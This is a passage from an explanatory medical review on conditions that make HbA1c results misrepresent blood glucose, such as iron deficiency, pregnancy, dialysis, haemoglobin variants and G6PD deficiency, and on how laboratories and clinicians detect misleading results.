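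The correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it would be exactly the same if iron deficiency added 0.66 points to everyone's HbA1c. To detect a constant error, the researchers would have had to compare HbA1c between people with and without iron deficiency who had the same average glucose, but their adjustment did not include glucose. They also classed people as deficient if their level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, was below 70 µg/L. Many of the studies in Souza and Domingueti's review used a limit of 15 µg/L, so some of the Ugandans classed as deficient probably had enough iron.

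These findings are compatible with the meta-analyses, which mostly concern people with anaemia. For iron deficiency without anaemia, Souza and Domingueti's pooled estimate was again 0.66 points, but it came from four studies and its interval started at 0.01. Only two of the six such studies they found reported a rise. Iron-deficiency anaemia probably raises HbA1c on average, but nobody can predict by how much for a given patient. An effect in people who are short of iron but not anaemic remains unproven.

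### Pregnancy

In early pregnancy, the body makes more red cells and the cells do not live as long, which lowers HbA1c. Average glucose also falls, and its effect on HbA1c is hard to separate from that of the red cell changes.

*Pregnancy Status Is Associated with Lower Hemoglobin A1c among Nondiabetes Women* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2022) compared women without diabetes, using data from NHANES, a national health survey in the United States. Mean HbA1c was 4.98% in the 592 who were pregnant and 5.26% in the 7,170 who were not. After adjustment for glucose, haemoglobin, age, weight and other factors, the gap was 0.24 points. Mean glucose was also lower in the pregnant women, at 84 mg/dL compared with 89. On the ADAG line, that difference is equivalent to 0.16 points of HbA1c, more than half of the unadjusted gap. The researchers found no difference in glucose after a similar adjustment.

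The survey had only one non-fasting glucose value for each woman. A single value is a poor guide to a three-month average, so adjusting for it cannot remove all of the real difference in glucose. The 0.24 points may therefore overstate the effect of young red cells.

The error can be larger in women with diabetes. Murphy (2019), in *Continuous glucose monitoring targets in type 1 diabetes pregnancy*, reports that HbA1c fell by up to one percentage point during pregnancy without any improvement in self-measured glucose. The women with the highest HbA1c had the largest falls, so the test could falsely reassure those whose glucose was most dangerous to the baby.

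The kinetic equation predicts part of this pattern. When the average age of red cells falls, HbA1c in mmol/mol falls by nearly the same proportion at every level, so a high result falls by more percentage points than a low one. A change in cell age that lowers an HbA1c of 5.26% by 0.24 points would lower one of 9% by about 0.5 points. A fall of a whole point would require a larger change in cell age, or a real improvement in glucose that the women's own tests missed.

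Later in pregnancy the growing fetus needs more iron, and iron deficiency raises HbA1c. Hashimoto and Koga compared 42 pregnant women in weeks 21 to 36 with 42 women of similar age who were not pregnant. Iron deficiency was about twice as common in the pregnant group, at 64%. Among the pregnant women, those with less iron had significantly higher HbA1c, but glycated albumin showed no such relation. Among the other women, the link between iron and HbA1c was weak and could have been due to chance. This fits the researchers' explanation that menstrual blood loss, which stops during pregnancy, offsets the effect of iron deficiency on HbA1c.

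Despite their iron deficiency, the pregnant women had a lower mean HbA1c than the others (4.88% against 5.14%). Their glycated albumin was also lower, which suggests that their glucose really was lower.

Murphy discusses a Swedish study of 186 pregnancies in women with type 1 diabetes that shows both stages. From the first trimester to the second, HbA1c fell from 6.9% to 6.3%, but average sensor glucose fell by only 0.4 mmol/L, equivalent to about 0.25 points. From the second to the third, glucose fell by a further 0.3 mmol/L and HbA1c did not change. Some of the early fall in HbA1c was a delayed response to a real improvement in glucose, because the first result still reflected glucose from before the pregnancy. Over the whole period, HbA1c fell by 0.6 points and glucose by the equivalent of 0.4, so comparing only the first and last results would have hidden most of the mismatch.

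### Kidney failure

Several factors lower HbA1c in people with kidney failure. *Diabetes technology in people with diabetes and advanced chronic kidney disease* (Galindo, Soliman and colleagues, 2024) lists anaemia, the shorter life of red cells when waste products build up in the blood, damage to the cells during haemodialysis (which cleans the blood by passing it through a machine), frequent transfusions, and treatment to stimulate red-cell production.

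The treatment is a version of erythropoietin, a hormone from healthy kidneys that prompts the bone marrow to make red cells. Hsieh cites a study of 102 haemodialysis patients in which each additional 10,000 international units a week was associated with an HbA1c about 0.6 points lower. HbA1c also fell more in patients whose count of newly made red cells rose more. Fructosamine was not comparably lower at higher doses, so lower glucose is an unlikely explanation. However, the study was observational, and doctors give higher doses to patients with worse anaemia, whose red cells may be short-lived for other reasons. Some of the 0.6-point difference may therefore be due to the anaemia.

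*Assessment of Hyperglycemia, Hypoglycemia and Inter-Day Glucose Variability Using Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (Divani, Georgianos and colleagues, 2021) reports on 37 haemodialysis patients with diabetes in Greece who wore a glucose sensor for a week. Patients who spent less than half their time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL had an average glucose of 193 mg/dL, and the others averaged 149 mg/dL. On the ADAG line, these averages correspond to HbA1c values of 8.4% and 6.8%, but the measured values were 7.1% and 6.3%. HbA1c was therefore about 1.3 points too low in the first group and 0.5 points too low in the second, and the two groups' measured HbA1c did not differ significantly.

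These errors are approximate because the study compared only a week of sensor data with HbA1c, which reflects two or three months of blood glucose. The study also excluded patients with severe anaemia who had recently needed a transfusion, and their errors could be larger. HbA1c still helped identify patients who spent more than a tenth of their time above 250 mg/dL, with an area under the curve of 0.85.

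Kidney failure could also make HbA1c read too high. Urea builds up in the blood, and a substance formed from it attaches to haemoglobin, producing carbamylated haemoglobin. Analysers that sort haemoglobin by electric charge may count this as HbA1c. Galindo and colleagues still list carbamylated haemoglobin as a source of falsely high results, but NGSP's table of commonly used methods shows no significant interference in any method for which it has published data. In a laboratory that uses one of those methods, a dialysis patient's HbA1c is much more likely to be too low than too high.

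### Drugs that shorten red-cell life

Some drugs lower HbA1c without lowering glucose. Dapsone, an antibiotic for leprosy and certain skin diseases, damages red cells by oxidation, and the body removes the damaged cells early. Ribavirin, an antiviral drug for hepatitis C, also destroys red cells. If a drug reduced mean red-cell age by a quarter, someone whose HbA1c should be 7.9% would test at about 6.5%. The evidence on dapsone is mostly case reports and small series, so there is no reliable figure for the average error. The American Diabetes Association warns in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* that HbA1c may be unsuitable for diagnosing diabetes in people on HIV treatment.

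Doctors can easily overlook this error because they hope to see HbA1c fall. A patient who starts dapsone soon after a new diabetes drug may appear to have responded well to the diabetes drug when only the dapsone has lowered their HbA1c.

### Haemoglobin variants

In people with haemoglobin trait, who inherit a variant haemoglobin from one parent, the error depends on the laboratory's equipment. NGSP lists how four common variants (C, S, E and D) affect dozens of methods. Most current methods are accurate with all four. But the Tosoh G8 analyser gives wrong readings with all four in its standard mode and with none in its variant mode, so changing the setting can remove the error.

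Raised fetal haemoglobin, the form babies have before birth, is harder to deal with because this form has no β chains and so lacks the site that the HbA1c test measures. Some methods tolerate up to 30% fetal haemoglobin, while others give wrong results at less than 10%.

People with two abnormal copies of a hemoglobin gene, such as those with sickle-cell disease, also have red cells that die early, and many of them need transfusions. NGSP suggests glycated albumin or a similar test for them.

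Thalassaemia, in which the body makes too little of one of haemoglobin's chains, can make HbA1c read too high or too low. The direction depends on the assay and the type of abnormality, according to the case report *Unexpectedly Low HbA1c in a Patient With Newly Diagnosed Diabetes Mellitus*. Up to 40% of people in Kuwait may carry one form, alpha-thalassaemia trait. Carriers often do not know they have it, and an odd HbA1c result can be the first sign. *An incidental finding of a hemoglobin E variant in a diabetic patient* (Karki, Lamichhane and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who had had type 2 diabetes for about nine years before a spurious result led doctors in Nepal to find her haemoglobin E variant.

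The table gives the usual direction and size of each error. Sizes are in percentage points of HbA1c.

| Condition | Usual error | Reported or estimated size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemolysis | Too low | About 1.7 | Small comparison that fits the kinetic equation |
| G6PD deficiency | Too low | About 0.9 | Comparison with glucose tolerance tests |
| Recent bleeding or transfusion | Too low | Depends on the amount of blood | Well-understood mechanism; size calculated |
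| Iron-deficiency anaemia | Usually too high | Average 0.66; about 0.1 in a Korean survey | Many studies, very inconsistent |
| Iron deficiency without anaemia | Uncertain | Not established | Few studies with conflicting results |
| Iron treatment | HbA1c usually falls | Average 0.50 | Mostly weak before-and-after studies |
| Pregnancy | Too low, then partly offset by iron deficiency | 0.24 without diabetes; up to 1 with type 1 | Large survey and clinical studies |
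| Haemodialysis | Too low | About 0.5 to 1.3 | 37 patients; size calculated from sensor glucose |
| Erythropoietin treatment | Too low | 0.6 per 10,000 IU a week | Correlation in 102 patients |
| Dapsone | Too low | No reliable average | Mostly case reports and small series |
| Haemoglobin variant from one parent | None, too low or too high | Over 2 for haemoglobin D on one analyser | Direct comparisons of assays |

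### The gap between Black and White Americans

Black Americans have an HbA1c about 0.3 points higher, on average, than non-Hispanic White or Hispanic Americans, according to *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*. On the ADAG line, this corresponds to a 9 mg/dL difference in average glucose. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap reflects higher glucose. The GRADE results suggest that some of it does not, and Galindo and colleagues list overestimation of glucose in Black people among the test's disadvantages.

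The American Diabetes Association is more cautious, and finds it reassuring that HbA1c predicts complications about equally well in both groups. But a constant error would be hard to detect this way. If Black patients' results were all 0.3 percentage points too high, their risk would still rise just as steeply with HbA1c, and would only be slightly lower at each level. In the UKPDS, each percentage point of HbA1c was associated with a 37% difference in small-vessel complications, so 0.3 points would correspond to about 13%. Differences in income, blood pressure or access to care could easily hide an effect of that size.

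Even if the whole gap were an error, subtracting 0.3 points from every Black patient's result would be a poor remedy. About 11% of Black Americans carry a G6PD variant that lowers HbA1c by about 0.8 points in men who have it and 0.7 in women with two copies. For a man with the variant, the subtraction would increase the error from 0.8 points to 1.1. The Association advises against using race as a stand-in for genetic differences that researchers do not yet understand.

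### Does low oxygen raise HbA1c?

Life at high altitude is a natural test of Hsieh's hypothesis that low oxygen raises HbA1c by increasing red cells' glucose uptake. Hsieh cites a comparison of people with type 2 diabetes in Lhasa, at 3,650 metres, and in Beijing, near sea level, matched for age, sex and fasting glucose. Mean HbA1c was 11.9% in Lhasa and 10.4% in Beijing, although glucose after meals was lower in Lhasa (12.9 mmol/L, against 15.0 mmol/L in Beijing).

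The Lhasa figures are hard to reconcile. An HbA1c of 11.9% corresponds to an average glucose of 295 mg/dL on the ADAG line, but the patients' mean glucose after a meal, when it should be near its highest, was only 232 mg/dL. Either HbA1c overstated their glucose, or their glucose had recently fallen and HbA1c still reflected the earlier, higher levels. Matching on one day's fasting glucose cannot rule out the second explanation.

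Red-cell counts give the hypothesis some support. People with more red cells had higher HbA1c, even after adjustment for glucose after meals, weight and sex. A study of 1,401 Tibetan adults found the same association after adjustment for age and glucose. The correlation in the Lhasa study was 0.3, so red-cell count accounted for only about 9% of the variation in HbA1c. Neither study shows what causes the association. Longer-lived red cells would produce a similar pattern, but the Lhasa researchers thought this unlikely. Other work had found that red cells have a normal lifespan in people with high-altitude polycythaemia, an excess of red cells.

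Evidence from illness fits the hypothesis less well. People with severe sleep apnoea, whose breathing repeatedly stops at night, tend to have higher HbA1c, as the hypothesis predicts, but they also become resistant to insulin, which raises glucose itself. Children with heart defects that keep their blood short of oxygen reportedly have relatively low HbA1c, although greater glucose uptake should raise it. Hsieh suggests that their red cells may use up glucose faster than the blood supplies it. That is possible, but a hypothesis that can explain both high and low HbA1c needs independent measurements to test it.

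Hsieh proposes such a test, in which researchers would measure the glucose transporter on people's red cells and check whether those with more of it have a larger gap between HbA1c and average sensor glucose. Until someone does this, altitude is a reason to compare HbA1c with another measure, but no one can say how much to correct HbA1c for altitude.

### How many people in India have a misleading result?

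In February 2026, Samajdar, Joshi and colleagues published a Viewpoint in *The Lancet Regional Health – Southeast Asia* on the use of HbA1c in India, where more than 100 million people have diabetes. The test may not accurately reflect glucose for millions of Indians, according to Fortis Healthcare's press release *Standard Diabetes Test May Mislead Diagnosis and Monitoring in South Asian Populations* (2026). South First's *Why your diabetes diagnosis might be wrong* attributes this to widespread anaemia, inherited blood disorders and poorly regulated laboratories. Samajdar and colleagues recommended against using HbA1c alone and proposed adding glucose tests, with further blood tests where necessary, according to Medical Dialogues' *HbA1c May Not Reliably Reflect Blood Sugar Levels in Many Indians*.

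They first argue that conditions affecting HbA1c are common in India. The Viewpoint's figures, reported in South First's *India's go-to diabetes test under scrutiny as experts argue* (2026), are that anaemia affects 57% of Indian women and about 25% of men, and G6PD deficiency about 8.5% of the population. The Viewpoint also cited research in which G6PD deficiency delayed the diagnosis of diabetes by 4.1 years. That number appears to come from *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, a study of men in the United Kingdom, so the delay in India could be longer or shorter.

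A researcher at India's National Institute of Epidemiology replied that the Viewpoint had treated all anaemia as if it distorted HbA1c. The researcher argued that only severe anaemia makes the test unreliable, and that fewer than 2% of Indian adults under 70 have severe anaemia. The researcher added that fasting glucose tests require repeated visits, which cost daily wage workers income and lead some to abandon care.

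The second reply, Chakraborty (2026), *A call for national standardization and cut-off validation*, argues that glucose tests have serious faults of their own. The oral glucose tolerance test, which measures glucose two hours after a sugary drink, classifies 15% to 25% of people differently when they repeat it. Glucose in an untreated blood sample falls by 5% to 7% an hour at room temperature, so a high value can be missed if the sample takes a long time to reach the laboratory. HbA1c is stable in the tube and varies little from day to day. Chakraborty wants certified assays and diagnostic thresholds validated in India, and considers the Viewpoint's full set of tests impractical in a lower-middle-income country.

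Samajdar and colleagues cited an Indian study by Hardikar and colleagues as evidence that mild anaemia, and even iron deficiency without anaemia, can distort HbA1c. They argued that better laboratories cannot correct for red cells that live too long or too briefly. Tubes containing fluoride preserve glucose in a sample cheaply, and patients can check their own glucose at home once or twice a week.

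The first disagreement is about how severe anaemia must be to cause a meaningful error, and the evidence is poor. One Indian study in Elagib and colleagues' review reported a mean HbA1c of 5.2% without anaemia, 6.6% with mild iron-deficiency anaemia and 8.0% with severe. If mild anaemia had that effect, the average mildly anaemic person without diabetes would exceed the diagnostic threshold for diabetes. Other studies found no relation with severity, or lower HbA1c in severe cases than in moderate ones. The Korean survey's difference of 0.11 points suggests that mild anaemia usually has a small effect, but small effects still change the number of people diagnosed with prediabetes.

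Hardikar and colleagues followed only 116 people, but their results suggest caution in using HbA1c for diagnosis. HbA1c placed 25.9% of them in the range for prediabetes or diabetes, compared with 10.4% for the glucose tolerance test. The tolerance test confirmed only 20% of the abnormal HbA1c results, and only 7% among people with anaemia. Bhardwaj, a journalist who covered the dispute, quotes a specialist whose studies found that using HbA1c doubles the measured prevalence of diabetes in India. These findings reverse the usual pattern, since *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* notes that the tolerance test normally identifies more people than HbA1c does. The reversal suggests that HbA1c reads high in some Indian populations, although iron deficiency may not be the only reason.

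Chakraborty's point about repeatability is sound, but it concerns random error, not the lasting error that unusual red cells cause. Thresholds validated in India would help if everyone's results were wrong by about the same amount in the same direction, but iron deficiency tends to raise HbA1c and G6PD deficiency lowers it. A higher threshold would therefore spare some iron-deficient people a false diagnosis but miss diabetes in more people with G6PD deficiency.

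## How do clinicians catch a misleading HbA1c, and what happens when they do not?

Clinicians cannot tell a misleading HbA1c result from a sound one by looking at the result alone. Laboratories check that they measure HbA1c correctly, but someone still has to notice when a patient has a condition that distorts HbA1c or when another measure of glucose disagrees with the result.

### Checks in the laboratory

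The American Diabetes Association recommends using only assays that NGSP has certified. According to NGSP's *Obtaining Certification*, a manufacturer tests 40 patient samples that a reference laboratory also tests, and at least 36 results must agree within 5%. At an HbA1c of 6.5%, that allows an error of about 0.3 percentage points either way. The manufacturer runs this comparison at its own site under the best conditions. The certificate lasts a year and covers only the instrument and reagents used in the comparison.

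External quality testing shows how the same assays perform in ordinary laboratories. Three times a year, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) sends five blood samples to about 2,500 laboratories and compares their results with reference values. *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) summarises a survey in which between 96.8% and 98.8% of results for each sample were within 6% of the reference value. American regulations have allowed errors of up to 8% since January 2025, but CAP-accredited laboratories must still document how they correct any error above 6% (NGSP, 2026).

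A laboratory can pass these tests and still report a result on the wrong side of a diagnostic threshold. One sample in Rohlfing's survey had a reference value of 6.34%, in the prediabetes range. The 205 laboratories with a Tosoh G8 analyser reported an average of 6.55%, in the diabetes range, and the 190 with a Vitros analyser reported an average of 6.17%. Both averages differed from the reference value by well under the 6% limit.

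Larger errors can also get past quality testing. In 2025, hospitals in England discovered that one analyser, the Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210, was reading too high. *DSI Hb9210*, a safety notice from the British medicines regulator (MHRA), reports that some patients were misdiagnosed. Some also took medicines they did not need, according to The Independent's *Error means 55,000 patients require diabetes retests after potential misdiagnoses*.

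Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), written by laboratory specialists who worked on the problem, reports that one hospital, Luton and Dunstable, invited more than 11,000 patients for a new test, and about three-quarters came. For 45% of those retested, the old and new results differed by more than the method's permitted error. The new result changed the diagnosis from diabetes to prediabetes for 21% of patients, and from prediabetes to normal for another 21%. Some of these changes would have happened even with a sound analyser, because results close to a threshold often cross it on a second test.

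The specialists found that some laboratories had judged their performance against the average for other laboratories with the same analyser, rather than against the reference values. That comparison can't detect an upward drift shared by every analyser of one model. Very few laboratories tracked the average HbA1c of their own patients, though doing so would have revealed the drift months earlier. In Rohlfing's 2026 survey, the same model read slightly low, by 0.03 to 0.25 points.

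Certification and outside testing compare the measured HbA1c with the sample's true HbA1c, not with the patient's glucose, so they can detect only measurement error.

Haemoglobin variants are harder for laboratories to deal with, because the error depends on the patient as well as the assay. NGSP publishes a list of interferences, but a laboratory can use it only if it knows or suspects that a patient has a variant. Analysers that separate haemoglobin by electric charge often show a variant as an unusual pattern in their output. Lenters-Westra and colleagues point out that immunoassays and enzymatic assays produce only a number. A laboratory may therefore use an assay that is accurate for people with the common variants and never learn which patients have them.

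The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP) advises doctors to suspect a haemoglobin disorder if HbA1c is below 4% or above 15%, if it disagrees with the patient's own glucose readings, or if it changes sharply after the laboratory switches methods. But most of the errors described so far are too small to produce such extreme results. For example, an HbA1c result of 5.9% looks ordinary even when it should be 6.8%.

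### When HbA1c and glucose disagree

In the 2026 edition of *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, the American Diabetes Association recommends using plasma glucose to diagnose diabetes in people with certain conditions, including pregnancy, HIV, G6PD deficiency, some haemoglobin variants and disorders of red-cell turnover. It also tells doctors to look for an explanation when HbA1c and glucose show "consistent and substantial discordance". It suggests fructosamine or glycated albumin for monitoring such patients, but considers the evidence insufficient for using CGM to diagnose diabetes.

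These rules work only if the doctor knows about the condition or has measured glucose as well as HbA1c. British guidance for general practitioners recommends confirming a diagnosis by repeating the same test, but iron deficiency that raised the first HbA1c result will probably raise the second too.

Measuring both HbA1c and glucose does not always settle the diagnosis. If HbA1c is above the threshold but fasting glucose is normal, the Association tells doctors to repeat the HbA1c test and consider what might have affected it. A second high result normally establishes diabetes, even if fasting glucose is still normal. This rule is reasonable when the two tests detect different aspects of diabetes, but it leads to a wrong diagnosis if HbA1c is falsely high and nobody finds the reason.

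The Association does not define how large a discordance must be to count as substantial. Lenters-Westra and colleagues propose a threshold of 0.8 percentage points between laboratory HbA1c and the glucose management indicator (GMI), which is the HbA1c normally expected for a given average sensor glucose. They base the threshold on laboratory error. If quality checks allow errors of up to 6%, two laboratories can both pass while reporting 6.1% and 6.9% for a sample with a true value of 6.5%, a difference of 0.8 points.

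This argument supports 0.8 only as a rough guide. A patient's HbA1c usually comes from one laboratory, whose result should be within about 0.4 points of the true value. The threshold therefore leaves another 0.4 points for errors in the GMI. Permitted laboratory error also grows with HbA1c, but the proposed threshold stays at 0.8. At a true value of 10%, acceptable results run from 9.4% to 10.6%, a range of 1.2 points.

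Other researchers have used a threshold of 0.5 points, because a change of that size between two HbA1c results is a common reason to adjust treatment. Lenters-Westra and colleagues cite two studies of how often such gaps occur. Among 528 people studied by Bergenstal and colleagues, HbA1c and GMI differed by at least 0.5 points in 28% and by at least 0.8 points in 8%. Among 641 people studied by Perlman and colleagues, they differed by at least 0.5 points in half and by at least one point in 22%, and were within 0.1 points of each other in only 11%.

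Using the proposed threshold, doctors would investigate about one patient in 12 in the first study and more than one in five in the second, but they would still miss many distortions. Iron-deficiency anaemia raises HbA1c by about 0.66 points on average, which is below the threshold. Even a condition that lowers HbA1c by 0.9 points may produce a gap of only 0.5 points in someone whose HbA1c would otherwise be 0.4 points above their GMI. Lenters-Westra and colleagues therefore advise doctors to use their judgement about smaller gaps, especially if the same gap keeps appearing.

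A gap can also appear between HbA1c and CGM when both are correct. Someone who started taking corticosteroids ten days ago may have much higher glucose now than a month ago, and CGM will show the rise before HbA1c reflects most of it. Doctors should therefore compare results from the same period and ask about recent changes in treatment before looking for an unusual blood condition.

If the cause is a temporary disturbance of the red cells, such as bleeding or a transfusion, Lenters-Westra and colleagues recommend relying on CGM until the red cells return to normal, which can take six months. Red cell distribution width (RDW), a routine measure of how much the cells vary in size, can help show when the red-cell population has stabilised. In advanced kidney disease the problem may be permanent, and guidelines recommend against using HbA1c once the kidneys' estimated filtration rate falls below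 30 mL/min/1.73 m², about a third of normal.

### The second measure can be wrong too

CGM sensors measure glucose in the fluid between cells, where changes can lag behind those in the blood by 10 to 15 minutes. The delay should make little difference to a two-week average, but other errors can persist for days. If a patient sleeps on the sensor, or the skin around it becomes inflamed, the readings can be too low. Paracetamol and some other drugs interfere with certain devices. Two sensors of the same model can give different readings on the same person, and manufacturers do not yet have an agreed reference method for calibrating them. Lenters-Westra and colleagues recommend collecting 14 days of data, with readings for more than 70% of that time.

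Converting average glucose to a GMI adds uncertainty, and manufacturers often do not state which equation they use. The choice can matter, since an average of 172 mg/dL corresponds to an HbA1c of 7.6% on the ADAG line but 7.0% on the older DCCT equation. Wu, Guan and Cai (2026), in *Glycemic assessment when hemoglobin A1c is unreliable*, warn doctors not to treat the GMI as a corrected HbA1c, because when the two differ, either may be wrong. They recommend checking both measures before changing treatment.

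Fructosamine and glycated albumin reflect glucose over about two to three weeks. They depend on blood proteins, mainly albumin, instead of red cells. Patients can lose albumin through damaged kidneys or peritoneal dialysis (which cleans the blood through the lining of the abdomen), and malnutrition can also lower albumin levels. If the body replaces albumin faster than usual, each molecule has less time to collect glucose, just as haemoglobin does in short-lived red cells.

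Low albumin is also common in cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). The review *Hepatogenous diabetes in the era of precision medicine* warns that fructosamine may be unreliable when albumin is low, because it measures the total amount of glycated protein. Glycated albumin has agreed better with CGM in these patients, although altered protein turnover can affect it too. Lenters-Westra and colleagues add that glycated albumin assays are not yet well standardised.

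The table summarises the alternatives.

| Measure | Period it reflects | Main problems | Main use when HbA1c is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma glucose | The time of the sample | Varies from day to day; falls if the sample waits too long | Diagnosis |
| CGM | Usually the last 14 days | Sensor errors, some drugs, missing data | Monitoring, especially for low glucose |
| Fructosamine | Last 2 to 3 weeks | Low blood protein; possibly iron deficiency | Monitoring |
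| Glycated albumin | Last 2 to 3 weeks | Albumin loss or altered turnover; limited standardisation | Monitoring |

A second measure is most useful when the condition that distorts HbA1c does not affect that measure too. *Diagnostic Limitations of Hemoglobin A1c in the Setting of Compound Hemoglobinopathy*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient with sickle-cell disease and alpha-thalassaemia whose diabetes was not apparent from HbA1c. It recommends considering fructosamine in such cases, because neither disorder changes the proteins that fructosamine measures.

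Fructosamine may not be a reliable check on HbA1c in patients with iron deficiency. RACGP warns that iron-deficiency anaemia raises both measures and that an iron infusion lowers both. A doctor who doubts a high HbA1c might order fructosamine, find it high too, and conclude that the patient's glucose is high, when the anaemia has raised both results. If the patient then had an iron infusion, both would fall, and diabetes treatment would seem to have worked. The evidence for this effect is mixed, since Hashimoto and Koga found no link between iron levels and glycated albumin. But as long as a shared error is plausible, agreement between HbA1c and fructosamine is weak evidence that either is right. Plasma glucose or CGM would be a better check.

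Two measures can also agree for unrelated reasons. A patient on peritoneal dialysis may have a low HbA1c because their red cells die early and a low fructosamine because they lose albumin, so both results would understate their glucose. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend checking a patient's albumin and protein losses before using either protein measure to judge whether HbA1c is correct.

### G6PD deficiency

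Doctors usually know if a patient is pregnant or on dialysis, but few know if a patient has G6PD deficiency. More than 400 million people have this inherited enzyme shortage, and most have no symptoms unless a trigger such as an infection or certain drugs causes a sudden loss of red cells. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men need only one faulty copy to be deficient. Women with two faulty copies are also deficient, while women with one vary in how deficient they are, because each of their cells uses only one of its two X chromosomes.

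In *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, Martin and colleagues (2025) examined genetic data and health records from two British studies, UK Biobank (467,368 participants) and Genes & Health (43,011 people of Bangladeshi or Pakistani origin). About one in seven Black men and one in 63 Asian men carried a variant that causes G6PD deficiency, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 White men. Fewer than one in 50 of the affected men had the diagnosis in their records. Affected men's HbA1c was 0.9 points lower than other men's, although their glucose was almost the same.

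On the ADAG line, a man whose result is 0.9 points too low would not reach the 6.5% threshold for diabetes until his average glucose was about 166 mg/dL, instead of the usual 140.

Britain adopted HbA1c as its routine test for diagnosing diabetes after 2011. Among men diagnosed with type 2 diabetes since then, those with a G6PD variant were on average 4.1 years older at diagnosis than men without it (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.7). The estimate comes from very few carriers, with nine Black men and fewer than five Asian men in UK Biobank and 19 men in Genes & Health. The nine Black men were on average 7.4 years older at diagnosis than Black men without the variant (confidence interval 1.7 to 13.1).

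Lower HbA1c is a plausible cause of the delay, and before diagnosis the carriers had similar risk factors to other men. But the main analysis left out men diagnosed before 2011, when doctors relied on glucose tests. If carriers were also older at diagnosis in those years, HbA1c could not explain the whole difference. The analysis may also understate the problem, because it could not count carriers with undiagnosed diabetes.

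Among men with type 2 diabetes, carriers had 1.37 times the odds of small-vessel complications (1.01 to 1.86). Most of the difference came from eye damage; too few carriers had kidney or nerve complications for a reliable comparison. The results for heart disease and stroke were inconclusive. Martin and colleagues think the extra complications probably come from both late diagnosis and undertreatment, since doctors also use HbA1c to decide when a patient needs more medication.

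The lower end of that interval is close to no difference, but a much larger study points the same way. *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*, by Bentley and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of nearly 200,000 people with type 2 diabetes. Carriers of the variant had a higher risk of eye damage than other patients with the same HbA1c, and the difference in glucose accounted for the extra risk. This is what we would expect if HbA1c understates carriers' glucose and doctors base treatment on it.

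### How a low HbA1c reassures the doctor

The error can also affect other tools that use HbA1c. British doctors estimate a patient's ten-year risk of type 2 diabetes with a calculator called QDiabetes. One version uses only information such as age, weight, smoking and family history. If the estimated risk is high, the doctor measures HbA1c and enters it into a second version, which is supposed to be more accurate.

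Martin and colleagues entered two imaginary Black men aged 40 into the risk calculator, differing only in HbA1c. The first man had an HbA1c of 6.2%, the average among Black men without the variant who later developed diabetes. The second had 5.6%, the average among carriers who later developed it. The first version of the calculator gave both men a risk of 48.6%. The second version raised the first man's risk to 71% and lowered the carrier's to 30%. In Britain, only the first man would be diagnosed with prediabetes, which would entitle him to help with prevention and a yearly HbA1c test.

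Results from real participants were consistent with this example. Martin and colleagues found that, among Black men who later developed diabetes, adding HbA1c to the calculator reduced the share classed as high-risk by 75% in carriers and by 28% in other men. Adding HbA1c still improved classification overall in both groups because it avoided many false alarms, but the improvement was smaller for carriers.

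Bentley and colleagues studied Africans living in the United States who had no known history of diabetes, and gave each of them both a glucose tolerance test and an HbA1c test. Of the 521 whose G6PD status was clear, 54 were deficient, and none of them had known it. Their mean HbA1c was 4.6%, compared with 5.5% in the others, but the two groups' glucose levels did not differ significantly.

The glucose tolerance test found prediabetes or diabetes in 17 of the people with G6PD deficiency, including four with diabetes. HbA1c missed all 17, because no one in the deficient group reached even the prediabetes threshold of 5.7%. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 20%, but that would still be very poor. HbA1c was not a good screening test for the other participants either. It identified 98 (50%) of the 195 who had abnormal glucose.

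Young red cells, which had recently left the bone marrow, made up 2.9% of red cells in the deficient group and 1.5% in the others. This suggests that people with the deficiency were replacing their red cells faster, which is the usual explanation for their lower HbA1c.

One possible remedy is to lower the diagnostic threshold for carriers. Wheeler, Leong and colleagues (2017) suggested considering this in *Impact of common genetic determinants of Hemoglobin A1c on type 2 diabetes*, after finding that the most common African variant lowered HbA1c by 0.81 points in men. They calculated that doctors would miss about 650,000 African American adults by using 6.5% for everyone, instead of 5.7% for men with the variant and slightly higher thresholds for women with it. The paper describes this as 2% of African American adults with type 2 diabetes, but 650,000 is 2% of about 32 million, which is closer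 to the total number of African American adults.

Bentley and colleagues' results suggest that lowering the threshold would not be enough. All four people with both G6PD deficiency and diabetes had an HbA1c of 5.6% or less, so a threshold of 5.7% would have missed them too. Four people are too few to rule out the approach, but measuring glucose directly avoids the problem. The choice of glucose test also matters, because among all participants with abnormal glucose, about 36% had a raised fasting level and 89% had a raised level two hours after the sugary drink.

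The Association already tells doctors to use plasma glucose in people with G6PD deficiency, but this helps only those who know they have it. The advice to investigate when HbA1c and glucose results disagree also helps little, because a doctor who sees a normal HbA1c has little reason to order a glucose test. Martin and colleagues make the same point about guidelines that recommend a second test. Doctors tend to order further tests after a falsely high result, but may stop investigating after a falsely low one.

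### Can routine blood tests identify the people at risk?

Health services could test more people for G6PD deficiency. The World Health Organization recommends testing in populations where more than 5% of people have the deficiency, but few countries do this. A cheaper option is to search existing health records for people who probably have it and test only them. Pershad, Breeyear and colleagues (2025), in *A clinical algorithm to identify people … at risk for diabetes undertreatment*, developed such a search and assessed it in 122,307 people who identified as Black, using four large collections of health and genetic data.

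The method uses HbA1c, glucose and RDW from a single blood sample. It converts HbA1c to average glucose and subtracts this from the measured glucose:

glucose gap = measured glucose − (28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7)

The gap is normally negative because the researchers used fasting samples where they could, and fasting glucose is usually lower than the day's average. In most of the groups they studied, the median gap was between −20 and −26 mg/dL. A variant that lowers HbA1c by 0.8 points should raise the gap by about 23 mg/dL. The method classes someone as possibly deficient if either their gap is −15 mg/dL or higher or their RDW is 12 or lower, and as probably deficient if both are true.

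Pershad and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged people who had the variant) and recall (the share of people with the variant whom the rule flagged). For men, the "possible" rule had a precision of 31% and a recall of 81%. The "probable" rule had a precision of 81% but a recall of only 10%.

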